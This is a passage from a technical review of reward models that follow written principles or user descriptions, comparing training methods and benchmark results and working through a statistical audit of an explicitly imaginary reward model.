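| No principles in training or testing | 67.4% |
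| Supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO | 62.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning on the same data left the model 9 points worse than before training. Yu and colleagues suggest that it memorized the examples instead of learning to follow principles. Memorization is plausible with only 150 principles, since each appears in about 27 examples on average. The RPR fine-tune also used supervised learning and generalized well, but it used about 20,000 descriptions and trained on margins rather than written evaluations. The failure is therefore only weak evidence against supervised learning in general.

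The other method, *RLBFF*, takes its principles from human feedback. Wang and colleagues began with about 41,000 prompts, each with two responses and comments by up to three annotators. DeepSeek-V3 extracted principles from the comments and recorded whether the response met them. For example, if an annotator wrote that some code lacked explanatory notes, DeepSeek-V3 would record the principle "includes inline comments" with the answer "no". DeepSeek-V3 had to quote the part of the comment that supported each principle, and the researchers discarded principles whose quotation did not match the comment.

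They then kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same response had mentioned something similar. This cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. Merging duplicates from different annotators left 33,000 examples with 1,414 distinct principles. More than half of those are single words, such as "clarity". In a check of 126 examples, at least two of three people agreed with the extracted principle and answer 88.9% of the time.

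The reward model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, reads one response and one principle and predicts "yes" or "no". Its score is log P(yes) − log P(no). A clear but inaccurate response can receive "yes" under a principle about clarity and "no" under one about accuracy. But the filter left an average of only 1.27 principles per comment, so the model sees few direct contrasts of this kind. The model could also lower its loss by answering "yes" whenever a response seems good, regardless of the principle.

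On PrincipleBench, the model scored only 2.1 points higher than a conventional reward model that reads no principle. It had a larger advantage on RM-Bench, which tests chat, code, mathematics and safety. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the correct answer is plain and the wrong one has more detail and formatting, the model scored 80.5% and the conventional model 64.2%. On the easiest part, the conventional model led, 89.2% to 85.5%. The principles seem to have weakened a default preference for polished answers, and that preference helps only when the polished answer is correct.

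Wang and colleagues also measured how much the choice of principle matters at test time. The model normally received a principle suited to each category of question. When they gave it "accuracy of information" every time, its score fell from 83.6% to 81.9% on RM-Bench and from 76.3% to 70.9% on JudgeBench. Only the description changed, so the drop is direct evidence that the model uses the description.

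### More descriptions or more opposition?

The best evidence on this question comes from an experiment in which Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral RM on different mixtures of data. The mixtures drew on the Preference Collection, RPR, the Multifaceted Collection and UltraFeedback. The Preference Collection is the training set that accompanies Preference Bench, and its pairs are similar. A model can rank most Preference Bench pairs correctly without reading the criterion. An asterisk marks results on data of the same kind as the training data.

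| Training data | Examples | RPR scenarios | Multifaceted Bench | Chatbot Arena, informed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Mistral RM) | 0 | 74.9% | 67.9% | 85.9% |
| Preference Collection | 40,000 | 79.8% | 64.1% | 86.1% |
| Preference Collection, Multifaceted, UltraFeedback | 40,000 | 86.1% | 84.7%* | 88.3% |
| RPR, UltraFeedback | 34,000 | 96.2%* | 78.7% | 90.9% |
| All four | 60,000 | 96.2%* | 86.3%* | 92.1% |

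Training only on the Preference Collection, with 40,000 examples that included criteria, lowered the original model's accuracy on Multifaceted Bench by 3.8 points. Training instead on RPR and UltraFeedback, which included about 20,000 examples with opposed descriptions, raised it by 10.8 points. The benchmark was new to both trained models.

In a second comparison, on RPR scenarios, replacing two-thirds of the Preference Collection examples with Multifaceted and UltraFeedback examples raised accuracy from 79.8% to 86.1% at the same total size. In both comparisons, training worked better with data in which the right answer cannot be determined from the responses alone.

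The judge Prometheus-2 trained on 300,000 examples with criteria, about nine times the total used in the RPR fine-tune. But it was less accurate on both RPR scenarios and Multifaceted Bench than the original Mistral RM, which had no training on criteria.

Increasing the amount of data usually had a small effect. Adding 27,000 examples to the RPR mixture raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena by 1.2 points and changed it by less than a point on two other general preference tests. When Lee and colleagues tripled the number of system messages per instruction in training models to write responses, the average score rose from 4.14 to 4.17. Leaving the system messages out of training while keeping the same responses had a larger effect, lowering the score to 4.01.

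Wang and colleagues varied the amount of data by changing how similar the annotators' principles had to be:

| Similarity required | Examples | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11,000 | 81.9% | 73.7% |
| 0.8 | 33,000 | 83.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.7 | 95,000 | 82.8% | 72.3% |

The largest set performed worse than the middle one on both tests, probably because its looser filter also let in more principles that reflect one annotator's opinion or an extraction error.

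Opposition therefore looks more important than quantity once a dataset has tens of thousands of descriptions. But none of these comparisons isolates the effect of opposition, because RPR and the Preference Collection also differ in their prompts, their criteria and how their responses were made, and the RPR mixture also included UltraFeedback. A cleaner experiment would keep RPR's prompts and descriptions but replace one response in each pair with one that satisfies neither description. The other response would then be preferred under both descriptions, and any loss of accuracy on new opposed pairs would come from removing the opposition. Training on 500, 2,000 and 10,000 of the original pairs would measure the effect of quantity separately.

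### Following a description and guessing it

A model can follow descriptions well and still predict people's choices badly if the description is wrong. Pitis and colleagues express this as a bound. Let m be the true margin for a person, m̂ the model's margin, c the person's actual criterion and ĉ the criterion that the model receives. Then

|m(c) − m̂(ĉ)| ≤ |m(c) − m̂(c)| + |m̂(c) − m̂(ĉ)|

The first term on the right is the model's error when it has the correct criterion. The second is how much its margin changes when it receives the guessed criterion instead. Suppose the true margin is +2.0, and the model gives +1.5 under the correct criterion and −1.0 under the guessed one. The total error is 3.0, of which 0.5 comes from the first term and 2.5 from the second.

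Training on synthetic descriptions reduces the first term but can increase the second. The second term is zero for a model that ignores descriptions, because a wrongly guessed description doesn't change its scores. It can rise when a model learns to follow descriptions closely, because the model then follows wrong descriptions too.

This may explain the results on Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4 guessed the criteria behind real people's choices. Adding the criterion raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 77.2% to 78.1% and the original Mistral RM's from 77.6% to 79.3%. With 1,000 pairs, the 1.2-point difference between their final scores could easily be chance, but fine-tuning clearly brought no large advantage. The advantage appeared only with better criteria, which GPT-4 wrote after being shown which response the person had chosen. With those, the fine-tuned model reached 90.9% and the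 original 85.9%.

A reward model that writes its own principles has the same difficulty. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, which generates principles for each prompt before scoring the responses. In a preliminary experiment, self-generated principles barely improved the models' verdicts, but a filtered set did. If a filter uses the correct verdicts to choose which principles to keep, it has the same advantage GPT-4 had on Chatbot Arena when it had access to the person's choice. The result would then show that good principles help, but not that a model can find them for a new case.

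### From synthetic descriptions to real people

Gains on general preference tests are larger, but still modest, when researchers choose the description instead of a model. Pitis and colleagues wrote one description for each category of two existing benchmarks, such as "free of bugs" for code. On RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, the description added 3.3 points for the fine-tuned model and 1.5 for the original. On HHH, a set of 222 human preferences about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the fine-tuned model scored 91.9% and the original 90.5%, a difference of about three preferences.

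RewardAnything did not transfer well to principles with human labels. On PrincipleBench, Wang and colleagues measured its accuracy at 73.5%, compared with 89.5% for a conventional reward model that was given no principle. Part of the gap comes from the scoring rule, which gave RewardAnything credit only if it chose correctly with the responses in both orders. On JudgeBench, it was right 77.1% of the time when the better response came first, 65.1% when it came second, and 62.6% in both orders. Order does not explain all of the gap, because a version of the *RLBFF* model that reasons before answering rates each response separately and still scored below the conventional model, at 83.8%. Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason about mathematics and code give too much weight to correctness when the principle concerns something else.

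None of these tests measures whether a model can follow a description of an actual person. For each of the five users in the RPR experiments, for example, Pitis and colleagues assigned preferences at random to 20 examples and had GPT-4 Turbo describe a user who would hold them. GPT-4 Turbo then chose that user's preferred responses based on the description. The fine-tuned model's 80.3% therefore measures its agreement with GPT-4 Turbo's interpretation of profiles that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote.

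*RLBFF* uses comments from more than 7,000 people and filters out principles that only one annotator mentioned. This filtering makes the labels more reliable and suits a model meant to judge general quality, but it also removes many of the individual preferences a personalized reward model would need to learn.

Synthetic training data also lacks examples of people who do not want a response tailored to them. In the Multifaceted Collection, the response written for the description is always the preferred one. Skywork-Reward-V2 already chose personalized answers far more often than ChatGPT users did, and training only on pairs like these could make this worse. The vague descriptions in the RPR mixture do not address this problem, because they contain no personal details for the model to misuse. A developer could attach specific but irrelevant profiles to ordinary preference pairs and keep the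 original labels, to help the model learn when a profile should not affect its scores.

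## A worked audit of one reward model

Model A, which reached 80% accuracy on 500 prompts under two opposed descriptions, is imaginary, and so are all its results below. It is a generative reward model that writes a short comparison of the two responses and then names the better one. It samples its text, so it can give different verdicts on the same input.

The prompts come from 100 users, five from each. For each prompt, the auditor has the user's choice between two responses and a one-line description of what the user wants. A second line describes someone who would choose the other response. The auditor also has a profile of about 200 statements for each user. The order of the two responses stays fixed for each prompt, and the user's choice comes first in half of the pairs.

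### One-line descriptions

Model A was right under both descriptions on 310 prompts, under only one on 180 and under neither on 10. Its verdict changed in the first and last of these groups, which together make up 64% of prompts. Some of those changes could be run-to-run noise, so the auditor ran everything a second time. The two runs disagreed on 8% of prompts under the users' own descriptions and on 10% under the opposed ones.

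Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, derive the correction for a two-way decision. They were studying whether medical AI agents change their decisions when only the patient's demographic description changes. If δ is the change in the probability of a given verdict, then

expected share of changed verdicts = average repeat-run disagreement of the two conditions + average of δ²

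Of Model A's 64%, 9 points come from noise and 55 from the descriptions. The auditor has to measure noise under both descriptions because the amount can differ. For example, Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini repeated its own scores 90.2% of the time on a standard scale and 86.6% of the time on a reversed one.

A disagreement rate of 9% is realistic. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured rates from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. In *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), Qwen 3, the most consistent judge on one chatbot benchmark, gave the same judgment in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. When three runs are not unanimous, at least two of the three pairs of runs disagree, so on average two runs disagreed in at least about 26% of cases.

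Next, the auditor removes the description. Model A now picks the user's choice on 270 prompts (54%), down from 400 (80%) with the user's own description. On 171 of the 180 prompts where the model gave the same verdict under both descriptions, it gives that verdict again without a description, so it is using its default preference.

To measure the margins behind these verdicts, the auditor runs those 180 prompts another 20 times in each condition. That should be enough, since Yagubyan needed 11 runs on average for a majority vote to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. The margin is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of runs that choose the default response.

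| Description | Runs choosing the default response | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the default response | 96% | 3.2 |
| None | 95% | 2.9 |
| Favours the other response | 88% | 2.0 |

The three shares differ, so the model does not ignore the descriptions. On these prompts, a description that favours the other response lowers the margin by 0.9, but reversing the model's default preference would take a drop of more than 2.9.

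The same shares help to explain the 10 prompts on which the model was wrong under both descriptions. On a prompt where the default normally wins, this happens by chance when the model departs from its default under the description that favours it (4%) and keeps that default under the other (88%). Over 180 prompts, we would expect about 6 such cases (0.04 × 0.88 × 180), so the 10 observed are little sign that Model A interprets descriptions backwards.

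Setting the sampling temperature to 0 can reduce the noise by making the model always take its most likely next word. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless the model will also run at that temperature in use. A verdict that the model gives 60% of the time can become one that it always gives, so the audit would test different behavior from what users get. Temperature 0 also doesn't always remove the noise. One of the hosted models that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested still gave inconsistent verdicts at that setting.

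### Paraphrased and reversed descriptions

The auditor rewrites each user's description so that it shares no distinctive words with either response. This changes 55 verdicts, or 11%, while repeated runs with the same wording disagree on 8.5% of verdicts, averaged across the two wordings. The 2.5-point excess is the average squared shift in a verdict's probability, so a shift of 0.16 in every verdict's probability would be enough to produce it. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that a change rate close to the noise level is not evidence of no effect.

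The direction of the changes is more informative. Of the 55, 30 went from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right, which lowers accuracy from 80% to 79%. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, asks whether such a split could be chance:

z = (30 − 25) / √(30 + 25) = 0.67

A result beyond ±1.96 would be significant at the 5% level, so this one is well within the range expected by chance. When few verdicts change, *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends a variant called the mid-p test. This test kept the false-positive rate below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios examined and needed fewer pairs than the more cautious exact test.

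The paraphrase may still reduce accuracy, even though the measured change was not significant. The 95% interval for the change, calculated by the method below, runs from −4.7 to +2.7 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes in advance how large a difference would matter. If the auditor had set that limit at 3 points, Model A would not have passed. But even a 4.7-point loss would leave accuracy at about 75% with no shared words to rely on, so keyword matching cannot explain most of the correct verdicts.

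Negating the description gives a second check. "Cites nutritional facts" and "does not cite nutritional facts" contain the same keywords, so a model that only matched words would hardly ever change its verdict. Of the 400 verdicts that were right under the user's own description, 262 (65.5%) flip when the auditor negates it, compared with 310 (77.5%) under the opposed description. Model A responds to meaning, but the 12-point gap suggests that it sometimes processes "not" incorrectly.

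### Full profiles and other users' profiles

The auditor now replaces the one-line description with a profile and counts how often Model A picks the user's own choice. Similar users, who have each asked about the same subjects as the original user, also judged these 500 pairs and chose the other response on 200 of them.

| Input | Right | Accuracy | Own full profile minus this | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
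| Own profile, relevant statements only | 390 | 78% | −12 | −17.5 to −6.5 |
| Own full profile | 330 | 66% | | |
| Similar user's profile | 315 | 63% | +3 | −1.6 to +7.6 |
| Random user's profile | 275 | 55% | +11 | +5.2 to +16.8 |
| No profile | 270 | 54% | +12 | +5.9 to +18.1 |

The comparison with the similar user shows how to calculate an interval. Model A was right only with the user's own profile on 50 pairs and right only with the similar user's on 35. On the other 415 pairs, the swap made no difference. The advantage is (50 − 35) / 500 = 3 points. The variance formula in *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* uses the share of pairs on which the two conditions differ, here 85/500 = 0.17:

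standard error = √((0.17 − 0.03²) / 500) = 0.0184, or 1.84 points

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives −0.6 to +6.6 points. This is narrower than the interval in the table because it treats the 500 pairs as independent.

### Why the auditor should resample users

The pairs are not independent, because each user contributes five that share the same profile. If a profile is misleading or a user has unusual tastes, the model may get all five wrong. In the extreme case where each user's five results always agreed, 500 pairs would provide only as much information as 100 independent pairs.

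A cluster bootstrap allows for this. *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data* sets out the procedure, which for Model A would be:

1. Draw 100 users at random from the 100, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all five pairs from each user drawn, and calculate the difference in accuracy.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

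Resampling individual pairs instead would hide the correlation between errors from the same user. The bootstrap also needs a reasonable number of users. *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials* notes that the bootstrap's variance estimates are slightly too low, though this matters little unless there are very few clusters (here, users).

Suppose the bootstrap raises Model A's standard error from 1.84 to 2.33 points, which gives the interval of −1.6 to +7.6. The correction can be much larger. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

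The interval includes zero, so the audit cannot establish that a user's own profile works better than a similar user's. Its upper end still limits the possible difference to 7.6 points. The users disagree on 40% of pairs. If Model A followed both users' preferences with 66% accuracy on those pairs, the swap would lower accuracy by 0.40 × (2 × 0.66 − 1), or 12.8 points, which is above that limit. Most of the 11-point drop with a random profile must therefore come from something that similar users share, and subject matter is the obvious candidate.

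Testing four comparisons at once also raises the chance of a false positive. Holm's method corrects for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The three large differences in the table remain significant, with adjusted p-values below 0.001. Chandrahas (2026) stresses in *evalci* that the count must include every comparison run, including unpublished ones. When he applied the correction to a published ranking of nine language models, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were no longer significant.

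### How many pairs a 3-point advantage requires

By convention, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting the effect it is designed to detect, with a 5% risk of a false positive. To meet that standard, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). For Model A, that is 2.8 × 2.33 = 6.5 points, so an audit of this size would usually miss a true 3-point advantage.

If every pair came from a different user, the number needed would be

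n = 2.8² × (0.17 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 1,475

With m pairs per user, n must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the results of two pairs from the same user. Model A's bootstrap implies a ρ of 0.15, so with five pairs per user, n must be 1.6 times as large.

| Design | Pairs | Users |
|---|---|---|
| One pair per user | 1,475 | 1,475 |
| Five pairs per user | 2,360 | 472 |
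| Twenty pairs per user | 5,680 | 284 |
| Five pairs per user, five runs with each profile | 1,665 | 333 |

The last row shows the effect of averaging repeated runs to reduce noise. If repeated runs disagree 10% of the time with each profile, each profile contributes half of that, 0.05, to the variance of the paired difference. Together the two profiles contribute 0.10 of the total variance of 0.169, and averaging five runs cuts their contribution to 0.02. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), this kind of noise was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so repeated runs are often worthwhile. But they cannot replace users, because even with unlimited runs Model A would need about 1,490 pairs at five per user.

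Ordinary sample-size calculators can be badly wrong here, because many assume two separate groups. In an example from Kotawala (2026), *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, 1,028 pairs are needed, but three of the five tools and formulas he checked gave 515 when he applied the usual quick correction for pairing. It is safer to calculate from the share of pairs on which the two conditions differ, taken from a pilot. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that when this share is small, a smaller difference between the conditions can be detected.

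### How often the model misses the deciding statement

Model A's accuracy falls from 78% with the relevant statements alone to 66% with the full profile. Let m now be the share of pairs on which the model misses the deciding statement, and g its accuracy on those pairs. Then

0.66 = 0.78(1 − m) + g × m

When Model A misses the deciding statement, it may do no better than it would without a profile. In that case, g is 54% and m is 0.12 / 0.24, or 50%. But the rest of the profile may still help. If it helps as much as a similar user's profile would, g is 63% and m is 0.12 / 0.15, or 80%. In both cases, Model A fails to use the deciding statement at least half the time.

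Even when given only the relevant statements, the model gets 22% of pairs wrong. The default preference that outweighed one-line descriptions probably causes many of these errors.

### From results to diagnoses

| Pattern of results | Diagnosis | Test to confirm it | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed descriptions change no more verdicts than a repeat run, and margins stay the same | Description ignored | Use a description that names the better response | Train on opposed descriptions |
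| Unchanged verdicts match the default, and margins move the right way | Description read but outweighed by the default preference | Check whether verdicts flip more often where the default margin is small | Add opposed pairs that contradict the default, or subtract the default margin |
| A random user's profile lowers accuracy a lot, and a similar user's lowers it little | Topic used in place of preference | Swap in users with the same topics and opposite choices | Train on such users, with new pairings each time |
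| Accuracy is much higher with the relevant statements alone | Relevant line not found | Move the line to the top of the profile, then delete it | Select the relevant lines before scoring |
| Accuracy falls when paraphrases remove shared words, and negation rarely flips verdicts | Keyword matching | Put the wrong response's keywords into the description | Train on negated descriptions and ones that share no words with the responses |

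Several diagnoses can apply to the same model. Model A's default preference outweighs many one-line descriptions. With full profiles, it misses relevant lines and seems to rely on topic. The developer should start with the missed lines, because selecting the relevant lines before scoring could recover up to 12 points without retraining.

The evidence is strongest for training on opposed descriptions, as Pitis and colleagues did. Ma and colleagues' planner is some evidence for processing long profiles before scoring. The remedies for topic and keyword matching are inferred from the likely causes and still need testing.

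Subtracting the default margin also needs testing. In the stuck cases above, the margin was 2.0 when the description favoured the other response and 2.9 with no description. The difference is −0.9, so the verdict would follow the description. But the default margin also reflects real differences in quality, so subtracting it could let a response with serious mistakes win because it fits the user's tastes slightly better.

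### What a published report should state

A reader needs enough detail to repeat these calculations. For a text-conditioned reward model, that means:

- The model's version, the test date, the sampling settings, the number of runs and how the tester ordered the responses.
- Who wrote the descriptions, responses and labels, and how often human checkers agreed with the labels.
- Accuracy without a description, separately for each user or type of description, and the accuracy of a model trained without descriptions if there is one.
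- The shares of prompts on which the model is right under both opposed descriptions, under one and under neither.
- Each flip rate, with the verdicts it counts and the repeat-run disagreement in both conditions.
- Accuracy with the user's own profile, a similar user's and a random user's, along with how the tester chose the other users and how often their choices differ.
- Accuracy with the full profile and with the relevant statements alone, and the length of the profile.
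- The number of users, the pairs per user and whether the model saw any of those users in training.
- Every comparison the tester ran, with intervals based on resampling users and the smallest difference the test could reliably detect.
- The share of outputs that contained no readable verdict.

The last item can change a result. When Romanova and colleagues corrected how their software read models' answers, one system's accuracy rose by 4.5 points and another's did not change.

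If the reward model is a prompted judge, the report should also give results for several wordings of the judging instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors were 53% to 70% too small when they omitted variation from sources such as prompt wording and the choice of judge.

Each comparison can be reported on one line, such as "Own profile minus similar user's: +3.0 points, 95% interval −1.6 to +7.6, 500 pairs from 100 users, one run each." Publishing the verdict for every pair, along with an anonymous user number, would let others check the intervals and try different groupings.
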